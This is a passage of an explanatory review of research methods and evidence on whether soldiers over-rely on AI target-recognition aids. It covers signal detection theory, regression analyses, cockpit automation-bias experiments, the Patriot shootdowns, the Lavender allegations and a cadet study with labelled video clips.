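People sometimes change their minds after a second look, even without advice, so a study that asks them to decide twice should include a control group that gets a second look and no label. In the West Point control condition, the researchers told cadets that their team could not reach them and gave them no chance to revise. People may also stick to an answer because they have just committed to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a cadet who rejected good advice may have been confident in his first answer rather than distrustful of the aid. Their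 design also couldn't detect omission errors, because every cadet had to make a decision before the aid gave any advice.

Asking for a first decision before showing the advice is also an odd design for a gunner, because he can't take back a shot. In the field, an aid would normally put the box on his screen while he is still deciding. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed their cadets the labels from the start, which is closer to real use. They could compare decisions with and without labels, but they couldn't tell whether a particular cadet would have fired at a particular man without the label. Most researchers accept the artificial first decision to get that information. Raees and Papangelis found a first decision in 20 of their 22 studies, while four showed the advice from the start (some studies used both designs).

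A variant in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's first decision. This saves time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement, so they knew the AI agreed when none appeared.

When a staff officer estimates a quantity, researchers can measure how far he moves toward the aid's estimate rather than whether he switches. If he first expects a strike to harm ten civilians, the aid's estimate is four, and he settles on seven, he has moved half of the way. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice.

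### Better judgement or a readier trigger

An aid can produce both helpful and harmful reliance just by making the operator readier to fire, without making him any better at telling attackers from harmless people. Researchers separate changes in readiness to fire from changes in the ability to tell people apart using signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence.

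In the gunner's case, the "signal" is an armed attacker. The hit rate is the share of attackers he fires at, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people he fires at. The theory assumes every scene gives him an impression of threat. Attackers look more threatening on average, but some harmless people look more threatening than some attackers. He fires when the impression is stronger than a cut-off he has set, called the criterion.

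The standard formulas assume that the impressions from each group follow a bell curve and that both curves are equally wide:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the operator tells attackers from harmless people, and is zero if he can't tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is positive if he is reluctant to fire and negative if he fires readily.

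The percentage of correct decisions mixes how well people tell two things apart with how readily they say yes. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people trying to recognise faces. One says "seen before" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The other says it to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. They score 84% and 74% correct, but *d′*, which measures how well they tell old faces from new ones, is about 2 for both. The second person scores lower because they say yes more readily.

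Here is an invented example for the gunner. An aid puts the label "possible weapon" on everyone who is holding an object. The label gives him no information about which people are armed, but it does make him more nervous:

| | No aid | "Possible weapon" on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 34% |
| *d′* | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69 |
| *c* | −½ (0.84 − 0.84) = 0 | −½ (1.28 − 0.41) = −0.43 |

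His sensitivity has hardly changed. The share of attackers he shoots rises by 10 percentage points, which is helpful reliance, and the share of harmless people he shoots rises by 14 points, which is harmful reliance. On a test with equal numbers of each, his score falls only from 80% to 78%, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. But if 1,000 people pass through a checkpoint and 50 are attackers, the label would lead him to shoot five more attackers and 133 more harmless people.

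A useful aid can also shift the criterion, but in different directions for different people. The gunner should be readier to fire when the label is "rifle" and more reluctant when it is "camera". Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give a formula for the best cut-off when both kinds of mistake are equally bad:

*β = (1 − p) / p*

Here *p* is the probability that a person with that label is an attacker. The gunner should fire if the probability of seeing what he sees when the person is an attacker, divided by its probability when the person is harmless, is above the cut-off *β*. If *p* is 80%, *β* is 0.25, so he should fire even when what he sees is up to four times as likely for a harmless person as for an attacker. Few people would want a soldier to follow that rule. It is based on counting the killing of a civilian as no worse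 than missing an attacker, and a heavier penalty for wrong shots would raise the cut-off.

The size of the shift doesn't show how the operator used the label. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that tends to make operators agree with the aid will produce a shift. For example, an operator who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would also produce a shift.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to the advice itself. A hit now means accepting correct advice after a wrong first decision, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice after a correct first decision. The hit rate is therefore the relative AI reliance described above, and the false-alarm rate is one minus relative self-reliance. The resulting *d′* measures how well operators tell good advice from bad, and *c* measures their general willingness to accept advice.

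Signal detection works poorly when each person makes only a few decisions. If an operator never shoots a harmless person, his false-alarm rate is zero and *z* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. For an operator who sees six harmless people and shoots none of them, this gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5 / 7, or about 7%, all of which comes from the correction.

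### Choice experiments

A gunner may also react to clothing, to the object or to whether the person is a man or a woman. Choice experiments, which market researchers developed to study why people buy things, measure several such influences at once. Researchers call each influence an attribute and call its possible values levels. The attributes in the cadet study's 12 cabin clips were clothing, object and label.

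The set of 12 clips is orthogonal, meaning that every level of one attribute appears equally often with every level of the others. For example, each type of label appears on two rifle clips and two camera clips. If most of the wrong labels had been on cameras, researchers couldn't have told whether the label or the camera caused the mistakes. Each cadet watched only six of the 12 clips, so some comparisons are between different cadets.

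The researchers then estimate the effect of each attribute with logistic regression. If *p* is the probability of a correct decision, the model is:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. Each *x* describes the clip, and each *b* is an effect that the software estimates from the decisions. An attribute with two levels needs one *x*, for instance −1 for a rifle and 1 for a camera. The label has three levels and needs two:

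| Label | *x₁* | *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

This is called effects coding. It makes *b₁* the difference between a right label and the average of all three conditions. Helpful reliance, the gain from a right label compared with no label, is therefore *b₁ − b₂* rather than *b₁*. Harmful reliance, the loss from a wrong label compared with no label, is *b₁ + 2b₂*. These differences are in log-odds and need converting back into percentages. With invented values of *a* = 1, *b₁* = 0.5 and *b₂* = 0, operators decide correctly 82% of the time with a right label, 73% with no label and 62% with a wrong one, so helpful reliance is 9 percentage points and harmful reliance is 11.

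A model like this can still miss an effect that occurs with only one object. If false "rifle" labels mislead operators but false "camera" labels don't, the estimate for wrong labels averages the two effects. Researchers can add an interaction term, which lets the label's effect differ between rifles and cameras. The cadet study's published models did not include one.

The analysis also has to account for each person making several decisions. If 50 operators judge 12 clips each, the study has 600 decisions, but an operator who is quick to fire contributes 12 that resemble one another. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.2, an estimate of the overall firing rate is only as precise as one based on about 188 unrelated decisions (600 / (1 + 11 × 0.2)). Kahn and colleagues accounted for this by clustering their standard errors, which adjusts the margins of error for how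 similar each person's decisions are. The model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an experiment with 110 participants, goes further and allows both the baseline and the size of the effect to vary from person to person. For gunners, such a model could reveal a group that follows every label, even if the average effect is small.

### Conjoint surveys and trust questionnaires

Researchers also adapt choice experiments to surveys, usually under the name "conjoint design". Respondents read descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, and say how much they would trust each one. Averaging the answers over many descriptions shows how much each feature raises or lowers stated trust. The method works well for studying senior officers, whom researchers can rarely get into a laboratory, and systems that don't exist yet.

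In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. He varied how the military would use the AI, what the results would be and who would oversee it. He defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but his survey recorded attitudes rather than decisions made with a working aid.

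A trust questionnaire is a simpler measure. Kahn and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with seven statements about AI, including that it is sinister and that it is more accurate than humans. They scored each statement as the percentage of participants who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. But the statements were about AI in general, and somebody who likes chatbots may not trust a program that identifies aircraft. Participants also answered after the task, so a bad experience with the aid could have lowered their trust. The researchers suggest that future studies measure trust before and after the task.

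Even a well-timed questionnaire measures only trust, which can diverge from reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust stayed the same. It also cites a study of radiologists who rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

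After each clip, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked more specifically whether the labels had affected the cadet's decision positively, negatively or not at all. The answers record only the influence that cadets noticed. Cadets may not have noticed that a box drew their eyes to the object, and they may call a label helpful simply because it matched their own judgment.

### Response times, checks and confidence

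Labels can affect an operator without changing his decision. If a false "camera" label makes a gunner take two seconds longer to fire at an attacker, his decision still counts as correct, but a colleague may have been killed in the meantime. Researchers can detect the delay by timing the shot from the moment the rifle becomes visible, on the same clip with and without the label. A fast shot is ambiguous on its own, since the gunner may have followed the label blindly or seen the rifle clearly. In a test like the cadets', where the clip runs to its end, there is also no response time to record when he correctly holds fire. A "hold fire" button would provide one, but it would force him to commit earlier than he might in the field.

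To find out whether operators follow labels blindly, researchers can give them a way to check the aid's advice and count how often they use it before accepting that advice. They might add a button that enlarges the object but takes two seconds, or let a staff officer open the messages behind a recommended target. They should also count checks when the aid labels nothing, because an operator who examines every "rifle" label but never checks unlabeled scenes will catch false labels but miss the rifles that the software missed.

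Confidence ratings can pick up smaller changes. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. If a gunner's confidence rises from three to six after the aid agrees with him, the label has influenced him, even though his switch rate is zero. The cadets in the Australian study said only after each clip whether they agreed that they had made the right decision, so their answers can't show how much a label changed their confidence.

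Confidence ratings are most useful when researchers compare them with whether the operator was right. An operator who is less confident when he is wrong has some idea of when he needs help and should look at the label. Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, developed a measure called meta-*d′*, which estimates how well a person's confidence distinguishes his right decisions from his wrong ones, regardless of how confident he generally is.

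## Two predictions: aids prevent mistakes, or operators defer to their errors

Optimists and pessimists about decision aids both cite attacks that killed the wrong people. Optimists cite attacks in which soldiers misread a scene, and argue that software would have caught some of those mistakes. Pessimists cite attacks in which the software was wrong and operators went along with it.

### How often troops misidentify civilians

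Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) set out the optimists' case in detail in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They wrote it for CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In Afghanistan, the US military had assumed that civilians were dying because they were close to genuine targets. CNA found that about half the time, troops had mistaken the civilians for the enemy and aimed at them. Precision-guided bombs don't prevent this mistake, because the error is in choosing the target.

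Lewis and Ilachinski divide these mistakes into two types. In a misperception, civilians look or behave like a threat, as the man with the camera did to the gunner. In a misassociation, the troops have correct information about a real enemy but apply it to somebody else. For example, a drone crew follows a fighter's car into traffic and ends up following a similar car with a family in it.

The figure of one half is a share of the incidents in Afghanistan, not of deaths or of all 2,000 incidents. It is easy to misread because Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives both numbers in the same sentence.

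The journalist Azmat Khan got a similar result in Iraq using a method that did not depend on the military's own account of what it had hit. She and a colleague surveyed three areas that had been under air attack and counted 103 airstrikes, 20 of which had caused civilian casualties. In about half of those 20, they found no discernible target nearby, according to PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*. That is only about ten strikes, and the absence of a target doesn't show whether somebody misread a video or had the wrong address.

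Khan later sued the Pentagon to obtain its internal assessments of reported civilian casualties. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) analysed more than 1,300 of them, covering airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018. Some of the mistakes resemble the gunner's. A man the military described as carrying a weapon on his left shoulder had no weapon, and a "heavy object" someone was dragging into a building was a child, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. Other mistakes involved whole groups of people. In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, a page that reproduces Khan's reporting.

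### What a tireless detector might catch

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest giving software narrow tasks. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before they fire, so they can miss somebody walking towards it. Late arrivals of this kind were a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations. Software could keep processing the wider picture and warn the operator when a person enters it. It could also warn operators that they are no longer following the same car, or that vehicles have appeared beside a building since planners estimated the civilian damage a strike would cause. A detector for red crosses would help operators who use infrared cameras, which make colours hard to tell apart.

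A drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's Inspector General found that a child had been visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but was easy to miss. If software had detected the child and warned the crew that someone was entering the area, they might have stopped.

Athena AI's developers make a similar argument about workload. Roberson and colleagues want the software's alerts to reduce how much the person deciding on an attack has to track. In their example, the target is a vehicle driving through a town. That person has to consider where the weapon will land, what it will do to the vehicle, and which people and buildings are nearby, all of which can change as the vehicle moves.

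Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, would go further and put the detector inside the weapon. Scholz also co-wrote the Athena AI article. The pair suggest that a guided missile should recognise a red cross and abort the strike. People would still choose the targets, and the software could only block an attack when it detected something on a short protected list, such as an emblem, a hospital or a sign of surrender. Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just" AI, and consider it less likely to introduce fatal errors than software designed to work out everything the law and ethics permit.

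One objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon should respond only to protected things the planners did not expect. If the planners know about a false emblem, they can take it into account when they choose the target. A false emblem is also conspicuous, so a force could compare its location with the Red Cross's records. These answers work better for a building than for a man who raises his hands ten metres from a patrol, because nobody has time to check whether he is faking.

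Software that can only veto an attack has an advantage over software that labels threats. If it misses a red cross, the civilians are in no more danger than they would be without it. This assumes that the operator looks just as carefully as before, which pessimists doubt.

### How many mistakes software could prevent

A detector of misidentified people could prevent at most the half of incidents that involved misidentification, and in practice it would prevent fewer. In Iraq, American troops at checkpoints and in convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, mostly by firing at people or cars that seemed threatening. Many drivers had not noticed the warnings to slow down, and some mistook the soldiers' green warning laser for a signal to go. A detector could have labelled every one of those cars correctly without preventing any of the casualties. Lewis and Ilachinski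 recommend signs and rumble strips for this problem.

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts the incidents into 12 pathways to harm, and even a very good detector would block only some of them. Poor images would also limit a detector. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the Inspector General concluded a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul strike, and a detector would have had to work from the same video.

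Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as fitting what one already believes, may be a bigger obstacle. Khan told Democracy Now! (2021) that this bias was the main reason for misidentification in the Pentagon's records. In one case, an official from the American aid agency USAID understood a scene that military analysts had misread. One explanation Khan heard was that the official had sat through less of the analysis that led people to expect targets.

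Optimists might hope that software would supply the same fresh view, since it works without a theory about who lives in a house, but that depends on how the analyst interprets its labels. If he expects a fighter, he may accept "rifle" and dismiss "camera" as a glitch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect operators to accept outputs more readily when they match what the operators already believe. If so, the labels that could correct a mistaken operator would influence him least.

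These optimists offer little evidence from aids in service, which would settle much of this. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see militaries trying to field equipment to protect civilians. They add in a footnote that Australian field experiments had shown that recognising protected symbols was useful, but they give no error rates. Roberson and colleagues mention an independent evaluation of how people perform with Athena AI, but not its results.

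A military could collect better evidence by tracking the share of its strikes that harm civilians, as CNA did in Afghanistan. After commanders there changed their orders on airstrikes and checkpoints, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and the rate per operation also fell where CNA could measure it. A military could use the same measure to compare similar units with and without an aid. The Afghan changes required no AI, so the comparison should also include units that receive better orders and training instead of an aid.

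### Why pessimists expect deference

Pessimists accept that a decision aid can protect civilians, as Dorsey (2025) does in *Proportionality under Pressure* before turning to the risks. She mainly disputes the assumption that an aid's errors matter little because a person will correct them. Crootof states the objection bluntly: "Ensuring a human is in the loop is not a solution."

Speed is one reason operators may defer to an aid's errors. An analyst who receives one proposed target a day can read the intelligence behind it, but with a hundred a day he may have time only to check that each entry looks complete. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that some aids combine many steps of analysis into a single recommendation. An analyst who sees only "probable spotter" can't tell which step went wrong, if any did.

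Numbers can also make a judgement look like a measurement. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and a commander has to weigh the two. Some forces set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that determines how an attack is handled or who must approve it. Suppose the value is five and the software estimates four deaths. The commander may feel that the estimate settles whether the attack is lawful, although four deaths would be excessive if the target is unimportant. Dorsey warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified but in noncompliance with legal obligations".

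These arguments explain why operators might defer to an aid's errors, but not how often they do. For evidence of that, pessimists rely on laboratory research that began with aircraft cockpits.

### The first automation-bias experiments

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied whether cockpit automation causes people to make new kinds of errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into the red, they had to press the correct button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

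The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
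| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Pessimists cite these results for good reason, but the students with the aid still did better overall because it was right far more often than wrong.

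The figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable this aid could have been before it stopped being useful. On each event it handled correctly, it raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points. On the 12 events it got wrong, students with the aid responded correctly 5.64 times (88.67 − 83.03) and students without it 11.83 times (83.68 − 71.85), a loss of about 52 points per event. At those rates, gains and losses cancel out when the aid is wrong about 20% of the time:

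*0.8 × 13 ≈ 0.2 × 52*

The actual aid was wrong 12% of the time. Students might have followed a less accurate aid less often, so the 20% figure is only a guide. It also weights every mistake equally, which is reasonable for a button-pressing task but not for decisions about shooting people.

The students often failed to check the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so their reliance did not come from thinking it was nearly perfect. The attention they saved did not improve their performance on the joystick task, which was about the same in both groups.

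In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or telling students during training that they must verify the aid's instructions. Only explaining automation bias to students beforehand helped. Students given this explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

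If the same holds for soldiers, requiring a second person to approve each target may catch fewer errors than expected. But the pairs of students shared one screen and one aid, and the second student also had to solve multiplication problems. A second analyst with his own sources and no other work might do better.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Some pilots later "remembered" warning signs that would normally accompany the event but had been absent. A gunner who follows a false "rifle" label might likewise remember seeing a rifle and sincerely tell investigators so. Asking operators afterwards what they saw is therefore a poor way to find out whether the label misled them.

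In all these experiments, unlike in the gunner's situation, people had to look elsewhere to discover that the aid was wrong. Many of the students did not look away from the joystick task to check. The gunner is already looking at the man the software has labelled, so any contrary evidence is in front of him. The cockpit results are more relevant to a staff officer who would have to open another file to check a recommendation.

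### Shared blame and moral buffering

An operator can also follow an aid that he doesn't believe. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that the screen between an operator and the people he attacks can act as a moral buffer by distancing him from the consequences, and that he can place part of the responsibility on the software. She drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people were more willing to give what they thought were electric shocks when they could not see or hear the victim.

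Automation bias and moral buffering can both lead a gunner to fire, but for different reasons. With automation bias, he sees the label "rifle" and becomes convinced that the man has one. With moral buffering, he still has doubts but feels that the decision is no longer entirely his. A better picture might correct his belief, but it would do less to restore his sense of responsibility. Moral buffering could also make him readier to fire when the label is right, so a test that uses only wrong labels would miss part of the effect.

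Skitka's first experiment gives this idea some support. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have come up with that explanation only after making mistakes. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of this attempt checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

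Fear of blame can lead an operator to follow an aid's label, and whether that makes him more cautious depends on the label. A gunner who overrules the label "rifle" and loses a colleague will have to explain why he ignored a warning, so he has a reason to fire. He would also have to explain ignoring the label "medic", which gives him a reason to hold fire. A force that wants to protect civilians might therefore benefit if its operators defer to an aid that marks only protected people.

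### The Patriot shootdowns

Pessimists also cite real incidents, some of which are weaker examples than they appear. Crootof attributes the *Vincennes* shootdown partly to automation bias, because the Aegis system displayed the Iranian airliner with the symbol of a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues cite the same incident as an example of a crew rejecting correct output. According to the US Navy's inquiry, a crew member had reported a military transponder code that the ship's recorded data did not show for the airliner. The false identification therefore came at least partly from a person, and the case gives little support to either argument.

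Two incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are better evidence. The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software uses radar data to classify approaching aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew believed they were under attack.

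The British military's board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad for the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, so the jet did not answer the Patriot's electronic challenge. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

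On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, writes that a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, and the system fired because it was in an automatic mode. If he is right, the people involved had allowed the system to fire without realising it, and nobody had deferred to a recommendation.

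In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. With so many opportunities for error, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen.

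The crew that shot down the Tornado followed a wrong classification, as pessimists predict, but they had been trained to defer to the system, had only a radar track, and could not see the jet. The incident is good evidence that operators defer in this way when they have little time and little independent information, and weaker evidence about operators who can see the target.

### What officers alleged about Gaza

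The most serious recent allegations concern lists of people rather than radar tracks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*, which Dorsey cites. The officers said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, officers might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases, some of which involved police officers, civil defence workers or people who shared a name with a militant.

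The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and Israeli orders.

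Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that, without privileged access, it is hard to identify what role an aid played in a particular attack. The officers gave detailed testimony, but they were anonymous and each knew only part of the process. The military's description of its rules doesn't show how closely officers followed them.

Even if the allegations are true, automation bias may not be the main explanation. The officers said that the army had approved the use of the program's lists and did not require them to check why it had chosen someone. An officer could have distrusted the program and still spent 20 seconds on each name because those were his orders. Checking that the person was male would also have caught very few of the errors they described, since a male police officer would pass. An experiment on gunners who are free to overrule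 a label can't show how common this problem is. Researchers would need to study the orders, the workload and the information that reviewers receive.

### Moral deskilling

Some critics worry about how decision aids affect operators over years of use. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has called this effect moral deskilling. In her account, people learn to make good moral judgements by making them repeatedly, in situations that demand them. If software always tells a gunner who is protected, he may never learn to notice the signs himself or to stay calm while he looks for them.

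Moral deskilling could happen even if the aid were always right. The harm would appear when the aid failed, or when the gunner met a case it did not cover, such as a wounded man with no emblem. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who depend on complex AI for difficult decisions may lose their moral decision-making skills, and that returning to simpler systems might then be hard. They make this objection to more ambitious ethical software, but soldiers could come to depend on a simple emblem detector too.

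Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related claim that analysts may lose the ability to carry out complex assessments without the aid. An analyst could lose this professional skill and keep his moral judgement. He might still care a great deal about civilians but no longer know how to check a damage estimate.

A test that lasts an afternoon can't detect either kind of deskilling, because the participants arrive with the skills they already have. Researchers would have to train some units with the aid and others without it for months, then turn it off and give everyone the same hard cases. If the units that trained with the aid did worse, and had not been worse at the start, that would support the claim. They might instead do better, because an aid that pointed out the red crosses a trainee had missed could teach him to look for them.

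### What each view predicts for the same clip

Optimists often draw their best examples from aids that mark people whom nobody should attack, while pessimists draw theirs from systems that classify threats or propose targets. To compare the two views fairly, researchers have to apply both to the same aid and the same scene.

Suppose a blurred clip shows an army medic kneeling beside a wounded man. The medic has a rifle on his back and a red cross on his arm, and the aid labels both protected people and combatants. Researchers first measure how many operators shoot him when the aid is off, then compare that with three other conditions:

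| What the screen shows | Optimists predict | Pessimists predict |
|---|---|---|
| "Medic" (right) | Fewer operators shoot | Fewer operators shoot, but they also check less |
| "Combatant" (wrong) | Slightly more shoot, because most still notice the armband | Many more shoot |
| No label, although the aid is on | About as many shoot as with the aid off | More shoot, because they take the missing label as clearance |

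Showing operators a correct label does little to separate the two views, since Skitka's students also did better when their aid was right. Showing them a wrong label is a better test, but the size of the effect matters. Someone who expects aids to prevent mistakes can accept that a few more operators will shoot the medic when the label is "combatant", as long as the aid rarely makes that mistake and often prevents other mistakes.

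The condition with the missing label tests the optimists' claim that a protected person is no worse off when the aid overlooks him. If operators shoot the unlabelled medic more often than they do with the aid off, that claim is false, and a detector that finds most medics could still endanger the ones it misses. If they shoot the medic equally often in all four conditions, neither prediction holds, because on average the labels neither protected nor endangered him.

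## The finding that operators trust their own eyes

In the experiments at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, the labels on the screen did not clearly change whom the cadets shot. Neither the optimists nor the pessimists predicted this. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw more than what the software told them. These experiments come closer to the gunner's situation than any others published, but the data support this explanation less firmly than the main result suggests.

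### The 2023 pilot and its order problem

The team began with a pilot study in 2023. Molloy and colleagues planned to film role players with a camera on a disabled remote weapon, while an operator at a screen decided whether to press a disabled firing button. The pilot suggested that labels somewhat influenced moral decisions. But McLaughlin says that all the participants worked without the aid first, so practice, or an evening spent discussing the scenes, could have produced the same change.

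The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with the aid. Suppose practice adds 8 points to everybody's second score and the aid adds 2. People who get the aid second score 10 points higher with it (8 + 2), and people who get it first score 6 points lower with it (2 − 8). The average of those two differences is 2 points, which is the aid's real effect. Everyone in the pilot got the aid second, so in this example the aid would have appeared to add all 10 points.

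Another problem with the pilot is that it used real software, Athena AI. Both detectors and people are more likely to fail when the picture is poor, so if cadets do worse on the clips with wrong labels, the picture may be to blame rather than the label. For the 2024 study, the researchers therefore added imitation labels themselves so that they could decide which clips got a wrong one. They had finished collecting the new data by the time Boshuijzen-van Burken was due to speak about the subject in October 2024, at a symposium listed in a programme from NATO's Science and Technology Organisation.

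### Eighty-one cadets and twelve clips each

On 21 August 2024, 54 cadets took part using clear video. In September, 27 others saw a darkened and blurred version. The cadets came from all three services, and most were in their third year. Of the 81 cadets, ten had operated a remote weapon, in training or on a mission, four had combat experience, and 68 had played shooting games.

In a briefing of about ten minutes, the cadets learned how AI target recognition works and that the labels could be wrong. Each cadet then watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in random order, six from the rifle-or-camera series and six from the gun-or-phone series. The cadets aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire, which ended the clip.

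Cadets made the correct decision in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. The blur may not account for the whole drop, because the two groups also differed. In the second group, 44% were second-year students, compared with none in the first, and only 33% had taken the university's course in military ethics, compared with 57%. But 33% of the second group reported experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11% of the first. The researchers did not assign cadets to the two rounds at random, so nobody can separate the effect of the blur from these differences.

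### What changed the cadets' decisions

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fitted four logistic regression models, one for each series of clips in each round. The model for the rifle and camera clips in clear video has these coefficients:

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Object (−1 rifle, 1 camera) | −1.72 | 0.18 |
| Clothing (−1 military, 1 civilian) | −0.27 | 0.15 |
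| Right label | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No label | 0.14 | 0.21 |

A wrong label counts as −1 on both label terms. For a man in military clothing who carries a rifle and has a wrong label, the log-odds of a correct decision are:

*0.84 + 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.00 − 0.14 = 2.69*

That converts to a probability of about 94%. If the man carries a camera instead, only the sign of the object term changes:

*0.84 − 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.00 − 0.14 = −0.75*

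Under the model, the chance that a cadet shoots this man is now about 68%, although he is holding a camera.

The object had a statistically significant effect in three of the four models, but none of the eight label coefficients was significant. For the gun and phone clips, accuracy differed by the person's sex in both rounds. The researchers write that accuracy fell when a man replaced a woman, but their figures show it rising, from 92% to 97% in clear video and from 96% to 99% in blurred video. The model does not show whether cadets shot more unarmed women or spared more armed ones. Since the researchers reused the same few role players, the difference could also come from how one person moved or held the phone.

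### How large an effect the study could have missed

The right-label coefficient of 0.00 is not statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.21, it is still compatible with a large effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues code a wrong label as −1 and a right one as 1, so the difference between the two is twice the coefficient, with twice the standard error. The 95% range for that difference is 0 ± 1.96 × 0.42, or about −0.82 to 0.82, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.4 to 2.3.

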